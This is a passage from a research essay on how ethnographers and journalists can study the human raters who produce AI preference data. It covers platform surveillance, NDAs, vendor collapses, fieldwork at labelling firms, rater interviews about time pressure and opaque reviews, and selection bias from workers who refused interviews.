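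The groups gave her information that no company had offered. Brazilian workers were checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen and had to get through 40 an hour. Under that pressure, many used ChatGPT to help classify them. If preference raters do the same, some of what a lab buys as human moral judgment comes from another model. But people who join a support group are more likely than others to be struggling, so a group can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

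Remote tasks also disappear. In 2024, Dias found a project that asked for photos of children, and it is no longer on the platform. When a rating project closes, a rater may be unable to reopen the items she judged and review them with a researcher.

A researcher who can't sit beside a remote rater could watch her shared screen on a video call, but this would show an outsider confidential material, and the platform's software might record the call. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Outlier issued in August 2026 for projects with screen monitoring. The tool used on those projects captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The captures can include other browser tabs and notifications, so they could show an open call or a message from a researcher. An automated detection can lead Scale to suspend an account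 or withhold pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

Scale says the tool doesn't use the webcam or microphone. If that is right, it would not detect an ethnographer talking with John at his kitchen table. But a rater may not know or trust that. Outlier workers told The Guardian that another program, Hubstaff, monitored them constantly and could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale replied that the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately and not to "actively monitor" them. A rater who believes the workers has reason to avoid a researcher, even if what the company says is true.

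Identity checks make it harder for a researcher to take a rater's place. Outlier uses an outside firm, Persona, to compare workers' faces with their identity documents, and may repeat the check. The checks respond to a real problem, since AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced a black market in European accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar platforms. Outlier pays by local standards, so someone in a poor country can earn more through an account registered in a rich one.

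The black market in accounts is a concern for anyone who studies rating data, because a file may record that a woman in Germany preferred the gentle lie when a man in another country had bought her account and made the choice. A comparison of moral views by nationality would then be wrong for that item, and statistical checks would not reveal the error. AlgorithmWatch's investigation shows that accounts are for sale, but it does not establish what share of ratings comes from purchased accounts. Academics also recruit survey participants on Prolific, so their own studies may have the same problem.

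### The complaints against Outlier

The most detailed public claims about what a platform records come from a legal dispute. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and subjects them to invasive tracking and biometric checks.

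The complaints concern third-party trackers, which are separate from the screen-monitoring tool. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes two of the complaints. The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory, a service for analyzing how people use websites, logged cursor movements and typing. Reuters, which saw the complaints, reported up to 19 trackers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) adds, from the same Reuters report, that the Paris research collective DiPLab found it could turn the resulting file into a video replay of a whole work session.

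Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters on October 28. It said that it discloses its practices, that they require workers' consent, and that it monitors people to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' projects and pay accurately. Popular AI points out that Scale's notice bases screen monitoring on the company's "legitimate interests" rather than on consent. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. That complicates Scale's general statement about consent, but it doesn't settle whether the trackers were legal. No regulator had announced a finding on the allegations by early November.

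If DiPLab is right about the replay, the company or its service provider may hold a more detailed record of rating than any ethnographer could make. A replay wouldn't show why a rater paused or changed her mind, but a researcher could play it back to her and ask. Psychologists use this method, called stimulated recall, to help people remember what they were thinking. It would work far better than asking her about a task from months ago.

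A European rater could in principle request the file through the same right of access that the African content moderators used, but noyb says that four Outlier workers asked for their personal data and got no answer. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, asks whether the four countries' regulators will fine a company with no base in the EU. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but regulators may find it hard to collect a fine from one. Researchers should hesitate to ask Scale for the recordings directly, because the study would then rely on surveillance that some of the workers oppose. A rater who obtains her own file can decide what to do with it, within the limits of her NDA.

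### When the vendor changes

Ethnographers often spend a year or more at one site, partly so that people stop performing for them. Few rating projects last that long. Lambert puts a typical contract at about six weeks, so a year of fieldwork would cover eight or nine contracts, possibly for different clients, and the vendor may not last the year.

In 2024 Google announced it was ending its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Silva reports that Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees. Nobody has published the number of freelancers who lost work. The decision came a year after American workers on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, which makes a link plausible but doesn't prove one. Google said it wanted efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers.

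The move would have ruined a researcher's study even if Google had kept every rule in the guideline. The new suppliers would have had different raters, trainers and reviewers, and NVIDIA's experience with Scale AI and Translated shows how differently two vendors' raters can judge under the same client's instructions. If Gemini's raters had become more tolerant of white lies after the change, an observer couldn't have told whether Google had changed its policy or a new supplier had trained people differently.

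Scale also lost clients because Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, for $14.3 billion according to RTÉ. Google soon announced that it would leave, reportedly to keep Meta from learning its strategy, and other clients followed. Silva cites reports that Google had provided about $150 million, or 20% of Scale's revenue. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. It told SOMO that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

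Client lists go out of date just as quickly. In October 2026, noyb still named Google among Scale's best-known customers, more than a year after Google said it was leaving. noyb may have listed a former customer, or Google may have kept some work with Scale. An outsider can't tell which, so a researcher who assumed that an Outlier rater in 2026 was training Gemini could be wrong.

Sama's collapse removed a physical workplace. On April 16, 2026, it gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi because Meta was ending a large contract. Most of them worked on that contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026)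 revealed a letter in which Sama told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. An ethnographer who had started a year of fieldwork there in January would have lost many of her participants by May and the company before the year ended.

Researchers can still approach former employees, and some may speak more freely without an employer to fear, although their NDAs may still bind them. The company's records are less likely to survive. Anyone who wants a contract or an NDA from Sama, as the two former moderators did, will now probably have to ask whoever is liquidating the company, and should do so before the files disappear.

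## What ethnographers saw where they could get in

Even a company's own employees may be unable to reach the people who label its data. Morgan Scheuerman (2024), in *In the Walled Garden*, describes how colleagues inside a large technology company tried to put him in touch with its contracted annotators. They asked many data teams and the company's lawyers, and were told it was impossible because the annotators' contracts ruled out contacting individual workers or collecting information about them, including their race and gender. A study would have required new contracts.

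Scheuerman researches how companies build AI, especially systems that analyze images. His account draws on three studies with 86 participants and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation. The participants included engineers, product managers and researchers as well as annotators and content moderators, so not all 86 were raters. He has worked both as a third-party researcher, independent of the companies he studied, and as a second-party researcher, collaborating with a company under contract and usually under an NDA. On one project, employees were more willing to trust him because he had a company email address, but he never reached the annotators through inside access.

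Evidence from one unnamed company can't establish what every lab puts in its contracts. But if such clauses are common, they help explain why so few ethnographies of this work exist, and they limit what a company can learn about its own data. A lab that can't ask raters about their backgrounds can't check whether those backgrounds affect how they judge a question like the one about the father with dementia.

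### Working with a company under an NDA

Scheuerman has signed several NDAs. He published one study done inside a company, with permission and guidance from the team he had worked with. The company later revoked his access to the data, so he could no longer check the original material if another researcher questioned a finding. He also completed a study of how people perceive the importance of identity characteristics in computer vision, but never got permission to publish it. Readers see only the studies that companies allow to be published, and can't tell how the missing ones would change the overall findings.

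A company can also change what researchers are able to study. Scheuerman and an industry team wanted to use physiological tests to measure how content moderators react to harmful material. The company that controlled access to the moderators refused, because knowing certain things might make it legally liable and a leak would look bad. It approved a new design with interviews, surveys and card sorting, in which people arrange examples into groups. The team could learn what moderators thought about the material, but not how their bodies responded. A lab might offer a similar compromise on preference rating by letting a researcher ask raters about honesty and kindness but withholding the log of their choices. She could not then check their answers against the choices they made.

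A researcher who works inside a company for a long time can see relationships that workers might not describe to an interviewer. *Cleaning up data work* (2024), an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, draws on sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky's 19 months of participant observation at a San Francisco startup, where he took part in the work he studied. The startup used contractors in the Philippines for routine information processing. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, identifies it as AllDone, an online marketplace for local services.

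AllDone's managers tried to make their dealings with the contractors feel fun and friendly, which obscured the vast inequality between them. The contractors acted as grateful clients and treated the managers as generous patrons, which strengthened the managers' sense of responsibility for them. An interviewer who heard only the gratitude might take it simply as job satisfaction. This kind of relationship could also affect moral ratings, since a rater who feels grateful to a reviewer may defer to the reviewer even when she isn't afraid of losing pay.

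AllDone itself used the contractors' work, so Shestakofsky was much closer to the fourth stage, use, than a visitor to a vendor would be. But the contractors weren't comparing chatbot answers, and his fieldwork is fairly old. *Working Algorithms* (Shestakofsky 2018), his dissertation, drew on 19 months at a software company and appeared four years before ChatGPT.

### Visiting a willing vendor

After failing to reach the large company's annotators, Scheuerman looked for a proxy, a similar group he could reach. He used LinkedIn to contact an acquaintance from a workshop, who connected him with a data production company, and he spent a long time building a relationship with its chief executive. He chose the company because it might serve companies like the one that had turned him away, though not necessarily that one. It later introduced him to some of its clients, whom he hadn't been able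 to reach from inside the large company.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) gives one of the most detailed accounts of what happens inside such vendors. It reports on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Both hired people from poor or vulnerable groups, a model called impact sourcing. The researcher who did the fieldwork signed an NDA at each company and could not reveal its clients.

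In Sofia, a client wanted every face in a collection of photographs labeled by sex, age group and ethnicity, with seven ethnicities to choose from. The researcher asked Ali, the project manager, how anyone could tell whether a woman was over 65. He zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said that everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him a question about the project. They were making difficult judgments, some of them about race, without experiencing them as judgments. If Ali had said by telephone that the work was easy, a researcher might have believed him.

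A potential client asked annotators in Buenos Aires to count the vehicles entering a gas station and to invent the categories themselves. They soon disagreed about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Although they were free to decide, they tried to guess what the client would value. When annotators were unsure, the question usually went to a reviewer, then to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to the client.

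Elisabeth, a reviewer there, said she had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She then decided that she had "been wrong all along". If the rater who chose answer B for the dementia question reacted the same way, her reviewer would have changed the rater's opinion as well as her rating. A researcher who later asked the rater for her own view of white lies might hear the lab's view because she had sincerely come to hold it.

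The way the researchers chose their sites limits these findings. They picked impact-sourcing companies partly because those companies responded most openly, and partly because the researchers expected to see clear hierarchies and more visible tensions over power there. This made them more likely to find clients in control. In Sofia, the founder proposed the interviewees. Most annotators there worked from home and came to the office for briefings or when a manager wanted to correct them, so an observer in the office saw them at their most supervised. It is less clear how they made decisions alone at home.

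More recently, for *Making Data Work Count* (2023), Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues visited two Indian annotation centers between June and August 2022. One of the four co-authors worked at Google Research, so a researcher at a large technology company can take part in a study of annotators at an outside vendor. The team found that managers treated everything as countable, from tasks and working hours to quality, and that the counts gave clients authority over the work. Such counts could be misleading on moral questions. A rater who spends five minutes on the dementia question looks slow and, if she then disagrees with the reviewer, inaccurate.

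### Joining a platform as a worker

Researchers can open an account on a platform without getting their study approved. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) signed up for three platforms operating in Venezuela, without the platforms' help, and completed tasks to learn how the platforms worked. ("Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the mix of rules, habits and objects through which power operates.) They asked the moderators of workers' Facebook and Discord groups for permission to recruit there, and some of the people they met shared task instructions. Including documents from an outsourcing company in Argentina and others found online, they collected 210 sets of instructions. They also interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients.

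The Argentine company, called Alamo in the other study, is almost certainly the Buenos Aires company in the 2020 study. Both studies include workers code-named Nati and Elisabeth and report the same hourly wage. Both also found that clients make the final decisions, but part of that agreement comes from the same people at the same company.

The Venezuelan tasks were much closer to moral judgment than counting trucks was. Gonzalo, who labeled hate speech, said the client would not consider "kick the latinos out" hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If he followed his own reading, the client would mark his work wrong. On another task, the researchers saw an image they considered plainly antisemitic, but under the instructions, workers could not count such content as racist. Someone with only the finished data might conclude that Venezuelans don't recognize antisemitism, when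 the workers were following the instructions.

In one task that closely resembled preference rating, workers saw two lists of search suggestions and chose the better one. Workers on a different rating task read in the instructions that the client valued their "individual opinion", but also that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. A worker with an unusual opinion couldn't know whether it would be valued or judged low-quality.

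Miceli and Posada also found guides that workers had written for one another in Spanish, with translations, examples and advice on avoiding bans. One, for a hate-speech task, included a warning to treat it only as a guide. A researcher who relied on a project's official guideline might never discover these guides without joining the groups where workers share them.

### Hiring raters for interviews

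Scheuerman also advertised on Upwork, a freelancing site, for annotators who had worked for private companies. He found that payment helped recruit these workers but meant less to well-paid engineers, some of whose employers don't let them accept it. The freelancers could describe their experience but not name their clients. An advertisement can reach people vendors wouldn't introduce, but it attracts those who are looking for work, and the researcher hears about ratings without seeing any.

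An ethnographer could see some of this work by writing two answers to an invented question and paying the same freelancers to compare them while she watched. This would show her how they judge the answers without exposing a client's material. But it would leave out the reviewer and the risk of a ban, which may most affect their choices on a real project.

The table compares the four routes using one study for each. None of them reached the stage at which a frontier lab uses preference ratings.

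| Route | Study | What the researchers could see | Stages reached | What they could not publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a company under an NDA | Scheuerman's study of moderators | Moderators' opinions of harmful content | Judgment, as moderators described it | Depended on company review |
| Visiting a willing vendor | Miceli and colleagues | Briefings, image labeling and reviews | Instruction, judgment and correction | Clients' names, and one client's labels for car damage |
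| Joining a platform | Miceli and Posada | Instructions, tasks and workers' groups | Instruction, the researchers' own judgments, and correction through workers' accounts | They quoted instructions but disguised the platforms' names |
| Hiring raters for interviews | Scheuerman's Upwork interviews | No live work | The first three stages, from memory | Clients' names, which the raters could not give him |

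### The anthropology of closed institutions

In "Up the Anthropologist" (1972), Laura Nader urged her fellow anthropologists to study powerful people and institutions, not only people without power. She called this "studying up". Nader admitted that powerful people are busy, scattered and often unwilling to take part, but pointed out that anthropologists had faced difficult access elsewhere. She said they could use interviews and documents where they couldn't live alongside their subjects. Scheuerman adopts studying up in his own analysis.

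The vendor studies only partly follow Nader's advice. They examine how clients exercise power, but the researchers mostly observed refugees in Sofia and young people from poor neighborhoods in Buenos Aires, because their employers were willing to admit a researcher. The person who wrote the list of seven ethnicities never appears. Miceli and her co-authors tried to make up for this by interviewing staff at a Berlin company that buys labeled images, though not from either vendor. One of its engineers, Dean, said, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." By that definition, even a rater's carefully considered moral objection to a guideline is noise.

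Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, where secrecy kept him away from much of their work. He lived in the town, took part in its social life and interviewed scientists outside the classified areas. In "Studying Up Revisited" (1997), he recommended "polymorphous engagement", or meeting people in many places, sometimes online, and collecting evidence from many kinds of sources. Researchers studying raters might meet them in a Discord group, at a training center or at a union meeting, and might also use court filings. However, raters in ten countries may have only a code name in common, whereas Gusterson's scientists shared an employer and a town.

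Nick Seaver, who studied the developers of music recommendation systems, adapted this approach to software companies in "Algorithms as Culture" (2017). He advised ethnographers to scavenge for evidence wherever they can find it, and to treat the way people grant or refuse access as evidence too. On that view, the clause that stopped Scheuerman's colleagues is evidence of how the company organizes annotation. It doesn't reveal the company's motive, which may have been to protect workers' privacy or to keep enough distance that no court would treat it as their employer. Seaver also warned against assuming that everyone in a company shares one view. Scheuerman's case supports this, since some employees wanted the study to happen and the contracts prevented it.

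### Fieldwork since ChatGPT

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which an ethnographer watched people do preference rating for a frontier lab. One may exist in a thesis or a journal that the search missed.

The closest recent work includes *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), an eight-month ethnography of platform workers in Bangladesh, conducted in stages between May 2024 and August 2025. The researchers gained access through six computer training centers and a rural development organization. They observed classes and interviewed people with at least six months' experience of platform work, such as annotation, image labeling or content moderation. Training centers are useful sites for studying work done at home, because trainees gather there and no AI company controls access. But observing classes can show only how people prepare for the work, and the researchers did not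 recruit specifically for experience with preference rating.

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that direct evidence is scarce. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether psychological strain changes raters' choices. It finds good evidence of strain in content moderation and safety labeling, but calls direct evidence from preference ranking "limited". In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality from 1972 to 2026. They struggled to find any that described how teams make decisions during a project, so they interviewed ten people themselves. All ten held research roles, though some had worked on annotation in industry labs.

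### Can a vendor stand in for a frontier lab?

Scheuerman suggests that what his Upwork annotators experienced might apply to the technology industry more widely. For preference rating, this suggestion is easier to defend about who has authority than about how raters think.

In OpenAI's early work, the InstructGPT researchers settled unclear cases themselves, as clients of the image vendors in Buenos Aires and Sofia did, but with fewer people between them and the labelers. Coyne quotes the researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences".

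Anthropic's early work fits this pattern less well. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and annotators, describes the crowdworkers in a 2022 Anthropic study. The researchers mainly hired Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and selected the most prolific. They wrote that they "did not filter workers based on agreement or other direct measures of label quality". A worker who preferred the gentle lie told to the grieving father would therefore not have been screened out for disagreeing with the researchers. Two leading labs treated disagreement quite differently in the same year, which nobody could have predicted from studying the image vendors. By 2024 Anthropic was using data work platforms, which may apply their own filters.

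How raters form a judgment is harder to infer from a proxy. A client that wants scratches marked on a car knows what its product needs and can say where a scratch ends. A lab may have no settled view about whether a daughter should correct her father, so it might answer a rater's question with a new rule or not answer at all. Raters' circumstances also differ. Olivia, one of the Venezuelan workers, relied on a platform for all her income and paid for her own insulin. She had far more reason to obey than a lawyer who rates legal answers in the evenings. The lawyer may also be less inclined than Elisabeth to conclude that a client who disagrees must be right.

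It isn't clear which way a proxy site would mislead. Vendors that admit ethnographers may treat their workers better than others do, and so hear more objections from them. But Miceli and her co-authors went looking for strong hierarchies, which probably made obedience look more common than it is.

Proxy studies are therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for in evidence about the labs. Ali's project suggests that raters may apply the lab's answer to questions they notice and send upward, but rely on their own assumptions when they don't notice a question. If so, raters' moral views would most influence answers that nobody thought were about morality. A recipe for a family with a small budget, for example, may reflect ideas about what poor people ought to eat.

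Elisabeth's story suggests a way to test whether a rater has changed her mind or only learned what reviewers accept. Suppose she agrees with reviewers on 60% of questions about white lies in her first week and 90% in her fourth. A researcher could then pay her to compare similar answers outside the project. If she goes back to preferring the gentle lie, she has probably kept her own view and hidden it at work. If she still chooses the blunt answer, the lab may have persuaded her, though she could also be acting from habit.

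### Joining without telling anyone

A researcher who wants to observe preference rating done for a frontier lab could apply to a platform, pass its tests and not mention her research. She would see real prompts, guidelines and corrections. Nader's students already worried in 1972 that they could get inside powerful institutions only by pretending to be someone else, such as a secretary.

The case for doing it is that the ratings may affect what a chatbot tells millions of people about honesty or death, and that a company can refuse every open request. A company can also protect itself better than most of the people anthropologists have studied. But she would also be deceiving the other raters, who would not have agreed to take part in a study. In the project's chat room, they might ask her for help, complain about a reviewer or admit to using a chatbot, thinking they were talking to a colleague.

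US federal rules on human-subjects research allow an ethics board to waive consent only if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The board may also require the researcher to inform people afterward. A secret study of raters could easily meet the practicability condition. Minimal risk is much harder to show when a platform can close a worker's account for breaching confidentiality. Changing names might not protect anyone, because a vendor with the chat log could search it for a remark the researcher quotes. On a project with 15 raters, even a paraphrase might be enough to identify the speaker.

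A researcher working secretly as a rater would also have to sign the NDA while intending to break it. Miceli and her co-authors signed NDAs, told the vendors they were doing research, and published what the agreements allowed. A promise obtained by a powerful company may deserve less weight than one made to a friend, but breaking it could lead vendors to watch other raters more closely. The prompts may also come from real users, who have agreed to even less than her co-workers have.

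Her ratings raise a smaller problem. If she chooses answers to see how reviewers react, she puts false judgments into a product that other people will use. Even if she rates honestly, she takes paid tasks that someone like Olivia might need.

Joining briefly to learn how the interface works, as Miceli and Posada did, is easier to justify than secretly recording colleagues. A researcher could do the tasks honestly, keep no copies of prompts, and use what she learns to ask better questions in interviews with people who know she is a researcher. She would still be bound by the NDA and should get legal advice before publishing even her own impressions. In workers' groups, she can ask the moderators first, as Miceli and Posada did. Some groups will refuse, because members may be breaking a platform's terms by talking there. A study can lose most of its evidence this way, since investigations like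 Dias's depend on such groups.

### What would make open fieldwork possible

Scheuerman's proposals would reduce the need for secrecy. He wants companies to stop excluding research from annotators' contracts, and to agree with visiting researchers on exceptions to their NDAs before a study begins. He thinks company reviewers should focus on removing names and trade secrets from a paper instead of blocking critical findings. He also suggests companies publish more about their clients, teach employees what their NDAs allow, and keep lists of people willing to talk to researchers.

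The change to annotators' contracts matters most for preference rating, because without it the other measures would mainly help people who study engineers. It may also be easier than it sounds, because projects are often short and a lab could add a clause permitting voluntary research to the next contract without reopening old ones. Raters would need to be able to refuse without their manager finding out, or a vendor could pressure them to take part.

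A list of volunteers would be less useful because, as Scheuerman acknowledges, people may sign up for personal reasons, and companies could use the list to promote workers whose views they like. For a study of moral judgment, a lab could do better by letting the researcher choose raters at random from a project and invite them herself. She should also get a written agreement to keep anonymized notes, since Scheuerman lost his data after the work was done.

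Scheuerman doubts that companies will do much of this voluntarily and expects it to require regulation. But companies have some reason to cooperate, because a lab that sees only corrected ratings may not know that its raters disagree with a rule, or that they have stopped reading the guideline and are following a colleague's notes.

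## What raters say in interviews, surveys and news reports

A lab could ask its raters whether they disagree with a rule. Academics, unions and journalists have been questioning raters for several years, mostly about pay and working conditions, and raters have often also explained how they decide on ratings. These accounts cover more companies than fieldwork does, including vendors that serve frontier labs, but they are limited to what raters remember and are willing to tell.

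The Verge and New York magazine published an early investigation in 2023. Its reporter, Josh Dzieza, worked a few shifts as an annotator and spoke to more than two dozen others, according to Longreads' *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023). At Scale AI, he had to follow 43 pages of instructions. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) quotes a few of these fussy rules, in which the client had decided in advance that he should label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armor.

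Later investigations reached people whose work is closer to preference rating. AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50, nearly all of whom wrote prompts for language models or evaluated the answers. In September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity released *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers. They surveyed 160 people between April and July and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Respondents worked for at least 28 vendors, and their job titles ranged from search quality rater to AI trainer.

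Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Only 17 of them worked for OpenAI's contractors, while 42 worked for Meta's and 24 for contractors of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. The interviews are therefore mainly evidence about moderation. Equidem's record of who refused to talk is more useful for studying preference rating.

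### Deciding against the clock

A rater who thinks hard about whether to correct the father with dementia may be unpaid for part of that time. A Telus rater told the union's interviewers that she might have five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video. If she took ten, Telus would pay her for five. At the $14 an hour that some Telus raters earn, that works out to $7 an hour.

A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Two workers on different continents told AlgorithmWatch that on some Outlier projects, a task expires when the time runs out and the worker is paid nothing for it.

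In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those, or at least a third of everyone surveyed, said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week.

Skipping could affect moral ratings more than other ratings. A question with two defensible answers takes longer than one with an obvious answer, so a careful rater has more reason to skip it. It may then go to someone who decides faster or sees no difficulty. The finished data would show a confident choice and no sign that other raters had skipped the question. None of the workers quoted in the survey report described skipping a question for moral reasons, so this is an inference from what they said about time.

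Workers' figures for speed need checking against one another. Altiorem reports that moderators in Colombia and Kenya had 7 to 12 seconds for each case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases in a shift. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes. The workers may have been describing different jobs, or they may have had long gaps between cases. The figures are good evidence that moderators felt rushed, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how long anyone spent on a decision.

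### Guessing what the reviewer wants

Many raters don't know how their employers judge them. In the union survey, half of respondents called the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, 36% very unclear, and 14% completely clear. A worker with experience on several platforms said that the platforms often gave no reason for rejecting a task: "How can you improve if you don't know that?"

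When reviewers don't explain a rejection, the rater has to guess the reason. If a reviewer rejected the gentle lie to the father, the rater might conclude that the project forbids all lies, that it forbids lies to patients, or that her explanation was too short. Each guess would lead her to rate the next question differently. An American teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch that an automated check had flagged two problems in her work. She fixed one, couldn't find the other before time ran out, and faced losing all her pay for the task.

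*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI projects and quotes a document for the people who review such work. The document forbids reviewers to tell raters why they suspect AI use, because raters could then hide it better. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. A rater who knows or suspects this might wait before submitting a choice that was obvious to her, or write her reasons less fluently than she could. Her attempt to look human would then affect any timings and explanations that a researcher later studied.

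Raters could guess less if they asked colleagues, but some employers restrict that too. In *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Fraizer (2025) reported for The Nation on GlobalLogic, which employed about 1,400 raters on a Google contract. In early 2025, GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, shortly after union members had used them to distribute a survey about pay and conditions. It later stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions, although it expected them to be 97% accurate.

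The 97% target leaves little room for moral disagreement. If GlobalLogic counts a rating as accurate when it matches the reviewer's, a rater can differ from reviewers on only three tasks in 100. If 10 of those tasks are contested moral questions and she matches the reviewers on all the others, she must still agree with them on at least seven of the 10, whatever she thinks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas gave the union's researchers the same figure and said that the guidance did not cover the range of answers raters saw each day. The two accounts only partly support each other, because Fraizer also relied on the union's organizers and members.

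Appeals don't always help. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told the union's interviewers that a reviewer without that expertise had marked her answer down. Managers advised workers to raise their average by submitting more good tasks instead of pressing an appeal. She also said the company liked to call its projects objective, although they were subjective. If cases like hers were common, a lab might receive a reviewer's mistaken verdict even when the rater had a convincing argument against it.

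Higher pay doesn't remove the problem. In March 2026, The Verge published Dzieza's interviews with dozens of lawyers, scientists, writers and other professionals who train AI. Longreads quotes him as saying that they must satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes experts who can earn $150 an hour or more but are still easy to replace. So a lawyer who rates answers in the evenings may have more reason to please her reviewer than her other income suggests.

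Some of these experts can talk to the people who correct them. Longreads (2026) published an excerpt from an account by Fowler, a screenwriter who lost work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Fowler wrote scoring criteria and waited in line on a Zoom call, open 24 hours a day, to discuss tasks with a reviewer. A rater could use such a conversation to argue for the gentle lie, or could learn from it to stop. Interviewers should ask about specific conversations like these, because a rater is most likely to have heard a reason for a correction there.

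### Rules that raters reject

Raters in these interviews object much more often to how they must work than to the moral content of a guideline, but several of the working rules still affect moral judgment. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that the rules changed in late 2024 for people who rate answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google had previously encouraged raters to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but under the new policy they had to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training could then rate an answer about dementia on whether it sounded kind, without being able to judge whether its advice was safe.

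Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, objected to a different instruction. He said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes. If that is right, some judgments that Google bought from people were based on answers from Google's own model. By contrast, Cox's sources said that OpenAI's contractors may not use AI at all, and Mercor, which employed two of the three sources, confirmed that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects.

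A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they ignored the answers and chose at random, or deliberately chose the worst one. The contractor felt guilty about the work and wanted to sabotage the training, but wasn't sure this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer answer B, but a tenth of all raters choose whichever answer they think is worse. B then receives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74% of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B's lead in the reward model falls from about 1.39 points to 1.05. If the same tenth chose at random, B would receive 77%. Both results resemble ordinary disagreement, so an outsider with only the votes couldn't tell that some raters were hostile.

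An interview with one anonymous contractor can't establish how common sabotage is, but it is still valuable because hardly any other method could have uncovered the motive. Researchers reading a log would see the bad choices but couldn't tell whether they came from malice, carelessness or an unusual opinion.

Much less of the testimony concerns moral conflicts like the one Gonzalo, the Venezuelan worker, described when he had to label an ethnic slight as harmless. This doesn't show that raters mostly agree with the labs' moral rules, because the union asked mainly about pay, training, time and health, and Equidem was documenting harm to workers. NDAs also make a moral objection harder to voice than a complaint about time, because explaining the objection usually means revealing the rule.

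### The people who refuse to talk

Equidem, unusually, published how many people turned its researchers down. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee report that 68 of the 110 workers they approached in Kenya refused, as did 75 of 105 in Colombia. If everyone else gave an interview, 42 people spoke in Kenya and 30 in Colombia. The refusals create a risk of selection bias, because the workers who spoke may differ from those who refused.

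The refusal counts show how large that error could be. Suppose 80% of those who spoke said that a reviewer had penalized them for a judgment they still thought was right. The 80% is invented, not a figure Equidem reported. In Kenya, where 42 people spoke and 68 refused, 80% of those who spoke would be 33.6 people. If none of the 68 had the same experience, the share among all 110 would be 33.6 ÷ 110, or about 31%. If all 68 did, it would be (33.6 + 68) ÷ 110, or about 92%.

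In Colombia, 80% of 30 is 24 people, so the same steps give a low estimate of 24 ÷ 105, or about 23%, and a high estimate of (24 + 75) ÷ 105, or about 94%. The table adds a middle case, which assumes the experience was half as common among those who refused.

| Country | Approached | Refused | Spoke | Share if no refuser had the experience | Share if 40% of refusers did | Share if every refuser did |
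|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 110 | 68 | 42 | 31% | 55% | 92% |
| Colombia | 105 | 75 | 30 | 23% | 51% | 94% |

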